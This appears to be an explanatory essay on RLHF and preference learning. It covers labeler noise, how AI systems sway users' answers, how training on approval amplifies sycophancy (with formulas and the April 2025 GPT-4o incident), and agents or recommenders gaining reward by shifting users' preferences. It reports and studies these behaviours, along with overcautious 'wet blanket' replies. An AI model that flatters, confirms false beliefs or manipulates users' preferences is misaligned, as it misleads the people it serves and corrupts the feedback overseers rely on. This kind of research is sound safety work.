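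Converse's 13 in 20 allows the same doubt. He would have found this figure if 30% of people had fixed opinions and the other 70% flipped coins, since 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65. But he would also have found it if everyone had a real leaning and expressed it 77% of the time. If equal numbers lean each way, even three interviews can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict that 47.5% of people will give the same answer every time. After four interviews, the predictions are 39% and 36%. The political scientist Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that the answers were unstable more because the survey questions were vague than because people had no opinions.

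A developer who drops inconsistent labelers may therefore lose people with mild preferences and keep those with strong ones. Repeating a question at least gives an estimate of how mild a preference is, which a single answer can't.

### Changing the question to fit the algorithm

A developer can try to get answers that suit the algorithm instead of discarding those that don't. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with a driving game. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People learned these rules, then compared pairs of short clips.

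An RLHF algorithm can learn the wrong goals from honest answers if it is based on a wrong assumption about how people compare clips. Most RLHF algorithms are based on the assumption that people compare the points scored in each clip, known as the partial return. A rival model assumes that people judge each clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible driving. Suppose a vehicle is five moves from its destination and loses a point with each move. On path A, it drives three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin worth one point, so it scores −2 and ends up eight moves away. On path B, it drives three moves in the right direction, so it scores −3 and ends up two moves away. Someone who counts the points in each clip prefers path A, while someone who judges the driving prefers path B, which leads to a final score of 45 instead of 40.

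The researchers tried to move people towards one model or the other in three ways:

- Displaying each clip's points or regret made people's choices fit the intended model better. About 40 people took part in each condition.
- Training people to calculate points or regret also worked, with ten people per condition. When people then moved on to a different game, only the training in counting points still had an effect. Calculating regret seemed to tire them out.
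- Rewording the question had a small effect, with nine people per condition. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" made people count points significantly more than "Which path do you prefer?" did. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

After people trained to count points, their choices fitted that model more closely, but the algorithm learned worse goals from those choices than from untrained people's.

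Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to change how people expressed their goals without changing the goals. They could check the results because they had taught everyone the scoring rules and could see whether the algorithm learned to drive well. Nobody can check Dana's taste for warnings this way. If an interface showed a score beside each reply, the score would have to come from the system's guess about what she wants, and she might go along with it.

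Whether a new question improves measurement or steers the answers depends largely on how the developer uses them. "Which reply is safer?" works well for collecting judgments about safety. But if the developer treats the answers as Dana's overall preferences, the AI will become more cautious than she wants, because she was judging only safety. As a partial check, the developer can ask in two ways, interpret each set of answers using a model of how people answer that question, and see whether both sets imply the same preferences.

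### When the system answers first

Many systems show users a predicted rating before users give their own. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues altered the predicted ratings shown for TV shows and jokes. People gave higher ratings after seeing a higher prediction, even though they had watched the show or read the joke themselves. The effect was weaker when they had reason to doubt the system. A recommender trained on such ratings therefore learns partly from its own predictions.

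An AI's answer can change people's minds even without an explanation. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased. They changed their answer 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed, and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. Giving weight to a second opinion is reasonable in a task like this, but the participants didn't know this one was biased.

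Writing assistants can influence people less openly. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the rest had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue either for or against social media. Afterwards, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Both effects were modest, about 0.2 standard deviations.

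The assistant affected people's posts more than their opinions. People who used it were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the view it favored. Some probably accepted suggestions to save time, since the fastest writers' posts changed the most, but posts that took four to six minutes to write changed too. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, as did 30% of those who disagreed.

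Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), and people's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions shifted attitudes more than ready-made arguments did, and that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

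An assistant can also distort what a system records without changing anyone's mind. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their opinions on political issues, and an AI model turned each opinion into a paragraph. Participants were asked to edit the paragraphs until they matched their views, but they changed only 23% of them, mostly in minor ways. They may have left some of the others unchanged because they were accurate, and some because they were good enough. A developer who trained a system on these paragraphs would be training it partly on the model's own words.

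### Interviews that help people decide

An AI interviewer can influence people through leading questions. Samantha Chan and colleagues (2024) tested this with memories, which researchers can check. They had 200 people watch a video of a crime and then asked some of them misleading questions. A chatbot that asked the questions and affirmed people's answers produced 1.7 times as many false memories as a written survey, and over three times as many as no questions.

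Influence is harder to separate from help when the questions are about preferences. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like to read on the social network Bluesky. An AI then interviewed half of them about the feed's purpose, its topics and the style of its posts, while the rest wrote a second description from written instructions. Everyone compared the feeds made from their two descriptions. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed from the interview and 29% the one from their first description. Written instructions made little difference, with 33% preferring the second feed and 28% the first.

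One sports fan first asked only for posts about the Buffalo Bills and the Seattle Mariners. The interviewer asked whether updates should be strictly factual or could show some excitement. He answered "factual" and marked this as essential, and the final description told the system to avoid opinion, hype and banter. He preferred the resulting feed because the first one had contained a lot of opinions. The question seems to have helped him notice something he cared about, though he might have been just as happy with a little banter if the interviewer had never asked.

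Popowski and colleagues found that people often repeated the interviewer's suggestions, sometimes by copying and pasting them, and concluded that suggestions help people form preferences as well as express them. People who had the interview also gave lower ratings to posts based on their first description than people who had only written instructions. The researchers suggest that the interview made people think harder about what they wanted. If so, it also changed the standard they used to judge its results. The study measured satisfaction only once, right away, so it can't show whether people still wanted the same things a week later.

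Offering no suggestions also influences people's answers. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2026), ten people looked at AI-generated apps and, when prompted, asked for 332 changes. Several said that a polished design had kept them from thinking of alternatives, and one said they would have felt freer to change plain boxes. If a user doesn't complain about a finished product, the system may wrongly treat them as satisfied.

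A simple test is to compare people's views before they answer the system's questions, just afterwards, and again later. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people reflected on a policy with an AI before discussing it in a group. Their views moved 0.42 points on a seven-point scale during the reflection, compared with 0.24 in the control group. By the end of the discussion, both groups had moved about equally far from where they started (0.73 and 0.79). The AI seems to have made the change happen sooner without making it larger, although the two groups may have moved in different directions.

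### Choosing which replies to compare

A developer can affect what a model learns by choosing which comparisons people see, without influencing how anyone answers them. Suppose a warning adds 2 to a reply's value for Dana and extra length subtracts 1. Every comparison she sees pairs a long reply that has a warning with a short one that doesn't. The long reply is worth 1 more to her, so she picks it 73% of the time.

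Dana's choices show that a warning and extra length are together worth 1, but not how much each contributes. A fitting method that favors small weights would give each 0.5. The reward model would then score a long reply with the warning at 1 and a short reply with the warning at 0.5, so the chatbot would learn to write long replies. But Dana values the long reply at 1 and the short one at 2. Having her compare some long and short replies that both contain the warning would have corrected the mistake.

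The choice of comparisons can also decide whose preferences win. When five people honestly ranked three colors in the earlier Borda example, red beat blue by 7 to 6, although three of the five preferred blue. If a developer had asked them only about red and blue, blue would have won by 3 to 2. Nobody ranked green first, but including it helped red, because everyone ranked red above green and two people ranked green above blue. A developer could add green to make red win, or could produce the same result by accident. Checking the labelers' honesty would not reveal the problem. An auditor would need to know which pairs the developer chose and how often labelers saw each one.

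## How does training on human approval produce sycophancy?

People usually compare replies from a model already trained on earlier comparisons. If they tend to prefer replies that agree with them, this creates a feedback loop. Suppose Dana wrongly believes that two painkillers are safe to take together and asks the assistant to confirm it. One reply confirms it and another corrects her. If she and others prefer the first, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the assistant agrees more often. The next person with the same mistaken belief becomes more confident in it and gives the assistant a good rating. That rating is an answer the assistant has influenced, and it may help train the next model.

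In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants. They also found that human preference data favored replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after they controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. The researchers left open when training would strengthen this tendency rather than just pass it on to the model.

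### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, answered this with a theorem. They start with a model before RLHF and a fixed reward model. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, ideal training multiplies each reply's starting probability by a weight, exp(β × score), and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The number β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. For any prompt,

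change in agreement = Cov(agreement, exp(β × score)) / Z

Agreement is 1 for a reply that endorses the user's belief and 0 for one that doesn't. Z is the average weight across the starting model's replies. Because Z is always positive, training increases agreement exactly when the covariance is positive, which happens when agreeing replies have a higher average weight than the others. If the user's belief is false, more agreement means more sycophancy.

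Suppose 40% of the starting model's replies confirm Dana's belief, each of these scores 1, all other replies score 0, and β is 1.

| | Agreeing replies | Other replies |
|---|---|---|
| Share before training | 40% | 60% |
| Weight | exp(1) = 2.72 | exp(0) = 1 |
| Share × weight | 1.09 | 0.60 |
| **Share after training** | **1.09 / 1.69 = 64%** | **0.60 / 1.69 = 36%** |

The theorem gives the same answer. The covariance is 1.09 − 0.4 × 1.69 = 0.41, and dividing by 1.69 gives 0.24, which raises agreement from 40% to 64%. With β at 2, agreement would reach 83%. A developer could also generate several replies to each prompt, without changing the model, and show the user the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues proved a similar formula for this method. In the example, picking the best of two replies gives 64% agreement, and picking the best of eight gives 98%.

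This training produces less sycophancy in a model that starts out with high confidence in the correct answer. If 1% of its replies agreed with Dana beforehand, the same training would raise that share to only 2.7%.

Because the weights are exponential, a few replies with very high scores can decide the outcome. Suppose agreeing replies still score 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually tactful, scores 5. Corrections then average 0.5, half the score of agreement. With β at 0.1, agreement rises slightly, from 40% to 41%. But with β at 1, agreement falls to 10%, because the tactful corrections each get a weight of 148. In the same way, a few very high-scoring flattering replies can outweigh corrections that score better on average.

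### Where the higher scores come from

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of 1 between agreeing and correcting replies means that labelers pick the agreeing reply 73% of the time, so a gap of that size doesn't require an extreme bias. More generally, Shapira and colleagues proved that if the model describes labelers correctly, the average score gap equals labelers' average log-odds of choosing the agreeing reply.

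Agreement can win most comparisons and still get a lower average score than correction, because the score depends on log-odds. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09), so training with weak optimization would make the model agree a little less.

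Labelers who favor agreement may prefer a reply that endorses one user's left-wing claim and another that endorses a different user's right-wing claim, so a politically balanced dataset can still teach a model to agree with everyone. Screening out inconsistent annotators wouldn't help either, because annotators can consistently prefer agreement.

Labelers may favor replies that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, even when they know the user is wrong. Or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. If so, training on thumbs-up clicks and Arena votes would produce more sycophantic models than training on independent labelers' ratings, but nobody has tested this yet.

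To find out how often reward models favor agreement, researchers added a user's tentative opinion to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure" after a question about whether muscle can turn into fat. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate, and three public reward models scored them. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on these prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. A model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

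On most prompts, these reward models scored the correction higher. Even the 30% to 40% may be too high, because the two sets of replies could differ in tone and length as well as in whether they agreed with the user. Some prompts also had no mistake to correct. In one of three that the researchers picked at random, the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue.

### How strong is the preference for agreement?

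In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) studied the human choices themselves. They define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, since there is nothing wrong with endorsing a correct claim. They had an AI judge rate how agreeable each reply was, from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6), and assess whether the user's claim was valid. The judge matched the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 test examples.

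They applied it to three public datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply. Chatbot Arena contains votes by visitors to the leaderboard site, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable reply minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
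|---|---|---|---|
| **All claims** | **+10.6** | **+8.6** | **+1.5** |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which counts against the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them. Their conclusion fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment better than Chatbot Arena, where the largest gap in the paper's main results is for invalid moral claims. People who ask a chatbot to take their side in a quarrel seem to prefer answers that do so.

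A weak preference can have a large effect after training. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. As a rough illustration, suppose labelers also chose agreement over correction 59% of the time when the user was wrong. The score gap would be 0.36, and agreement would rise from 40% to 49% with β at 1, or to 80% with β at 5. The theorem describes what training does with a preference of any size, so it doesn't conflict with the Meta data.

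The papers disagree about how much human ratings are to blame. Shapira and colleagues treat sycophancy as a feature of what people prefer, and so suggest considering feedback based on rules or AI oversight. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the problem is limited to certain kinds of claims, users and labeling instructions. A reward model trained on HH-RLHF might learn to agree mainly when the user is right, but only if it can distinguish valid claims from invalid ones. Otherwise it would learn to agree in general, a danger Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge. Shapira and colleagues' tests suggest that current public reward models often can't make this distinction. Neither team trained reward models on the different datasets and compared the results, which would be the most direct way to settle the question.

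### Sources other than human ratings

Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily remove the pressure to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to write grading rubrics for an AI judge that reward values such as supportiveness. The prompt didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers trained versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on rubrics that emphasized each of 20 values, and other versions on rubrics that emphasized the opposite. The gap in how often the two groups agreed inappropriately grew from 0.34 points after ten steps to 2.95 points after 1,000, when the rates were 39.9% for the first group and 36.9% for the second.

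The gap is small. The researchers had also picked those 20 values from a list of 3,602 because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions. A model trained under a neutral judge scored 37.9%, so emphasizing a risky value added only about two points.

Information about the user had a larger effect and required no training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages written to get a model to agree with a particular fictional user. They gave the messages to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of that user. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, while somebody else's profile made little difference. Agreement rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini.

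The effect shrank to a total increase of 2.42 points when a long, unrelated conversation about science and coding separated the profile from the message. Previous chats with a user also had some effect, even when they came from a different fictional person. Real profiles may be sparser or less accurate than these, so the figures measure how sensitive the models are to such information, but not how often it misleads them in use.

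Some sycophancy is present before any training on approval. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from the base model, which has only learned to predict text, to the released one. They measured whether a suggestion changed the model's answers to multiple-choice questions and how far it moved the model's probabilities. Every base model shifted towards an answer that somebody endorsed in the prompt, and a professor's endorsement moved it more than that of a stranger who is usually wrong.

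When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," base models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. In the Tülu 3 family, the version trained only to imitate example replies gave in most, and later training on preferences reduced this tendency. In the OLMo 2 family, each training stage increased it. Training on human approval is therefore one of several sources of sycophancy, and a model may already have learned to give in before RLHF begins.

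### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over two days, April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version the next day and finished about 24 hours later.

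OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A few days later, it published a longer account describing several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and the company did not publish a test that removed one change at a time, so how much the click-based reward contributed is unknown.

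OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the new model's sycophancy. The model scored well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the testers' and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. Asking users whether they liked the model was unlikely to reveal the fault, since a model that had learned to please people would probably please these users too.

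OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when user tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which might help if people come to regret bad advice, but not if they never find out it was bad.

### What agreement does to users

People may not find out that a model was wrong to agree with them, because agreement makes them more confident. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame for a conflict. The forum had voted that each writer was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

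The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that was either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were two to three times as large in a second experiment, where 804 people read replies about an imaginary conflict. The sycophantic AI's replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain these effects.

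In both experiments, people rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9% higher. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would be teaching it to flatter users.

Cheng and colleagues compared two AIs, so the critical one may have caused part of the difference by making people less sure of themselves. Nobody knew who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some of those who felt more in the right may have been correct. The study also measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologized.

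A task with a known answer avoids the second of these problems. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to discover a rule that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated how likely their guess was to be right, and received another example from a chatbot.

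Even a perfectly logical person can become too confident in a guess if the chatbot picks examples to fit it. Suppose Dana is trying to work out the rule behind three-number sequences, using numbers from 1 to 20. She thinks two rules are equally likely, "even numbers going up by two" and "any even numbers." Only eight sequences obey the first rule, but 1,000 obey the second. If she sees 8, 10, 12 and assumes the chatbot drew it at random from the sequences that obey the true rule, the example is 125 times as likely under the first rule, so she should become 99% sure of that rule. But if the chatbot chose 8, 10, 12 because she had mentioned going up by two, the example is no evidence for either rule. Batista and Griffiths proved that such examples leave a group of logical people no closer to the truth on average, while each person grows more certain.

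| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

GPT-5.1 therefore had much the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm every guess. In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to praise people's thinking, and 11.8% found the rule, so the choice of examples may do more harm than the compliments. Batista and Griffiths don't claim that training on approval explains GPT-5.1's behavior, since the model may have interpreted a request for help as a request for examples that fit. They also note that a number puzzle has low stakes, and that people might react differently when a chatbot supports a political or personal belief.

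Either way, if a developer asks these users what they think or whether a reply was accurate, they will answer sincerely, but the system will have helped shape their answers.

### How sycophantic are recent models?

Rates of inappropriate agreement vary widely between models and kinds of conversation. Without a profile, the 14 models in the Meta study agreed inappropriately with 0.18% to 47.9% of the SycoDrift messages. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, but none of the leading models of late 2026. Models agreed inappropriately with 34% of the messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from those who seemed open to it.

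Those messages were written to tempt the model into sycophancy, so rates in ordinary use are probably lower. Anthropic studied 37,657 real conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked, among other things, whether Claude was willing to push back and whether its praise was in proportion to merit. According to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the classifier found sycophantic behavior in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Users can seldom check the answers on these two subjects.

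Anthropic reported in its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 that sycophancy had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses.

### Remedies that don't make models stubborn

The most direct remedy is to make agreement less rewarding. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty from the score of every reply that endorses such a belief:

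penalty = (1/β) × log(average weight of agreeing replies / average weight of other replies)

If the result is negative, the penalty is zero. In Dana's example, the penalty is log(2.72 / 1) = 1, which cancels the advantage of agreeing and leaves agreement at 40%. The resulting model is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced among all models that agree no more than the starting one, so it should keep most of the other benefits of training. The penalty does not remove sycophancy that the starting model already had.

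The penalty requires a program that can recognize false beliefs and tell whether a reply endorses them. Training may exploit that program's mistakes, for example by producing soft endorsements that the program classifies as neutral. Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman showed in 2024 that subtracting an agreement signal can reduce sycophancy when a system picks the best of several replies. Shapira and colleagues have not yet tested their version in training.

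A cruder penalty could teach a model to ignore users who are right. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested this with four small open models. They measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user merely suggested a wrong one, and how often it corrected a wrong answer after seeing real evidence. Then they trained the models to resist pressure.

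On a fact-checking dataset, this training cut the rate at which Llama 3.1 gave in by 33 percentage points, but it also cut the rate at which the model accepted good evidence by about 50 points. This trade-off was common, but on questions about obscure people and things, the same model gave in less and accepted good evidence more. Ma and colleagues then trained each model on examples of both behaviors, which improved both in nine of 16 combinations of model and dataset. They also found that many of the same internal components drive the two behaviors, which may be why it is hard to change only one.

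A test that counts only how often a model changes its answer can miss this damage. Suppose a model gives its own answer odds of 3 to 1 over the alternative, and a user's suggestion multiplies the alternative's odds by 5, so the model switches. If further training raises the starting odds to 20 to 1, the same suggestion no longer changes the answer, although it still multiplies the alternative's odds by 5. A helpful correction of the same strength would fail too. Yao and colleagues found that training after the base stage makes models much firmer in this way, whether or not their answers are right.

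Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers intervene earlier, by checking whether their preference data reward agreement with invalid claims and rebalancing the data before training. They also suggest withholding a user's profile when the task calls for factual correction. Neither change teaches a model to resist users in general, but someone still has to decide which claims are invalid, and raters may disagree about that too on moral and personal questions.

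## When does a system gain by changing the preferences it is meant to learn?

A system can win approval by agreeing with what users already think, as a sycophantic model does, or by changing what they want into something it can supply more easily. Suppose a news app's users want long investigative articles. Good ones are scarce, so the app can raise these users' satisfaction to only 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then asks a leading question, "Wouldn't you rather watch something light tonight?", and half of the users come to prefer short videos. The app has plenty of those, so these users' satisfaction rises to 0.9. Judged by their original preference, the same videos are worth only 0.2.

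| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction the app measures | 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75 |
| Average value by users' original preference | 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 |

An algorithm that maximizes measured satisfaction will pick the leading question, even if nobody designed it to persuade anyone. Framing effects can change an answer briefly, but here the preference itself changes, so the gain repeats in every session. If the question annoyed people enough to lower satisfaction by 0.6 once, the app would still have a net gain from the fifth session on, because it gains 0.15 in each.

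### Learning processes that an agent can rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while acting on it. In its main example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking is easy to succeed at and worth 10 to someone who wants to be a banker, while medicine is worth 1 to someone who wants to be a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing which parent to ask.

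A learning process assigns a probability to each possible reward function based on everything the agent has done and observed. The process is riggable if the agent's behavior can change the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it expects to end up with. The news app's process is riggable because a neutral question always leads it to "articles", while a leading question leads it to "articles" or "videos" with equal probability.

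A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts that the agent can discover but not change. In symbols, there must be fixed probabilities P(reward function | world) such that

P(reward function | history) = Σ P(reward function | world) × P(world | history)

where the sum covers every way the world might be. If the two parents always agree, the child's process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one just reveals what both think.

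An agent can gain by changing what it is rewarded for even when the learning process is unriggable, meaning that the agent's actions can't change the average reward function. Suppose a coin flip decides which color an agent plays at chess, and the agent earns a reward if that color wins. Before the flip, it can press a button to be rewarded if the other color wins instead. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the reward is for a white win, so the average reward function stays the same. The agent will still press the button, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

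A riggable learning process can lead an agent to act in ways that are bad according to every reward function it might learn. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because that earns 10 − 1 = 9 points and asking the father earns only 1, although a would-be banker and a would-be doctor would both consider asking her a waste. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, and that every riggable process leads to one under some relabeling of its reward functions.

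They also trained simple agents in a small grid, with the parents to either side, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Each move reduced the score by 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided asking. Without an answer, it gave the two careers' reward functions equal weight, so it scored taking the money at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. The doctor's reward function alone gave −0.1. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent went to ask her before taking the money, which reduced its score under the banker's reward function from 9.9 to 9.5.

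The proposed remedy is to base the agent's goal on what would have happened without the agent. An agent told to follow the instructions that someone will put in an envelope in an hour can write those instructions itself. It gains nothing by doing so if its goal is instead to follow whatever instructions the envelope would have contained had nobody switched it on. The news app would likewise aim for what users would have wanted if it had never asked its question. However, the app would have to estimate those preferences and ignore anything users learned from using it. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance.

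### Which preference should the system serve?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a person whose preferences can change. In a dynamic reward Markov decision process, each action can change both the outside world and the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how they judge the system. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so a designer has to decide which one counts. The paper defines influence by comparing how the person's reward function develops when the system acts with how it would develop if the system did nothing.

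The paper compares eight objectives:

| Objective | Preference that judges each action | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preference at that moment | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| Final reward | The person's preference at the end | Rewards any influence that ends in approval |
| Initial reward | The person's preference at the start | Resists later changes of mind and can still reward influence |
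| Natural shifts reward | The preferences the person would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping people improve on these, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The current preference, provided that preferences develop as they would have without the system | Forbids helpful influence and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The current preference, looking one step ahead | Rewards influence that pays at once and rules out planning |
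| Privileged reward | One preference that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and the system may still change the person's preference to something else |
| ParetoUD | Every preference the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Suppose a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He would rate the first one at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who rates each further one at +100. Real-time reward scores each round by Bob's preferences at that time. Two rounds of conspiracy theories add up to 0 and three add up to +100, so the system gains by converting him from the third round. Final reward uses the preferences he ends up with, so the system gains from the first round, because Bob is already a believer when he gives the rating. Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward to training recommenders for long-term engagement,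 and final reward to standard RLHF, since labelers judge a reply after it may have persuaded them.

Optimizing initial reward protects Bob if he starts out as a skeptic. If he is already a believer, the system keeps him one, and draws him back into believing if he starts to have doubts. Optimizing initial reward can also push someone away from the preference the system serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his initial ambition persuades him to become one, and he then rates every day at −10. Natural shifts reward and privileged reward fail in the same example.

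A system that looks only one step ahead doesn't gain from slow conversions like Bob's, but it can gain from clickbait, which gets a click today and loses the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. But a longer horizon also gives a system time to make up the reward it initially loses by influencing someone. Carroll and colleagues proved that, in a simple class of cases with two possible preferences, a system that maximizes real-time reward over a long enough period will always change the person's preference if the long-run average reward is higher after the change.

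ParetoUD permits influence only if it is "unambiguously desirable", meaning that the result scores at least as high as inaction under every preference the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that can't be improved under one of those preferences without becoming worse under another. The news app's leading question fails because it scores 0.4 under users' original preference, while inaction scores 0.6. A tutor who helps a student reach a goal she would hold under all her possible preferences could pass. But for Bob only inaction passes, since any conspiracy theory would score below inaction under the skeptic's preference.

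A better formula may not solve this. Suppose the system gets Bob to take up jogging, which he dislikes now and would love later. The numbers could be the same as for the conspiracy theories, though many people would approve of the jogging. The difficulty would remain even with perfect measurement, because the paper already assumes that the designer knows all of the person's possible reward functions and what would change them.

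### Recommenders that move their users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested these incentives on simulated users. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees, and it drifted towards whatever the user expected the recommender to offer. Users with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The researchers trained three recommenders: one to maximize immediate engagement, one to maximize total engagement over ten rounds, and one with the same ten-round goal plus a penalty for moving users' tastes.

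They scored each recommender's choices by users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the "natural" tastes users would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
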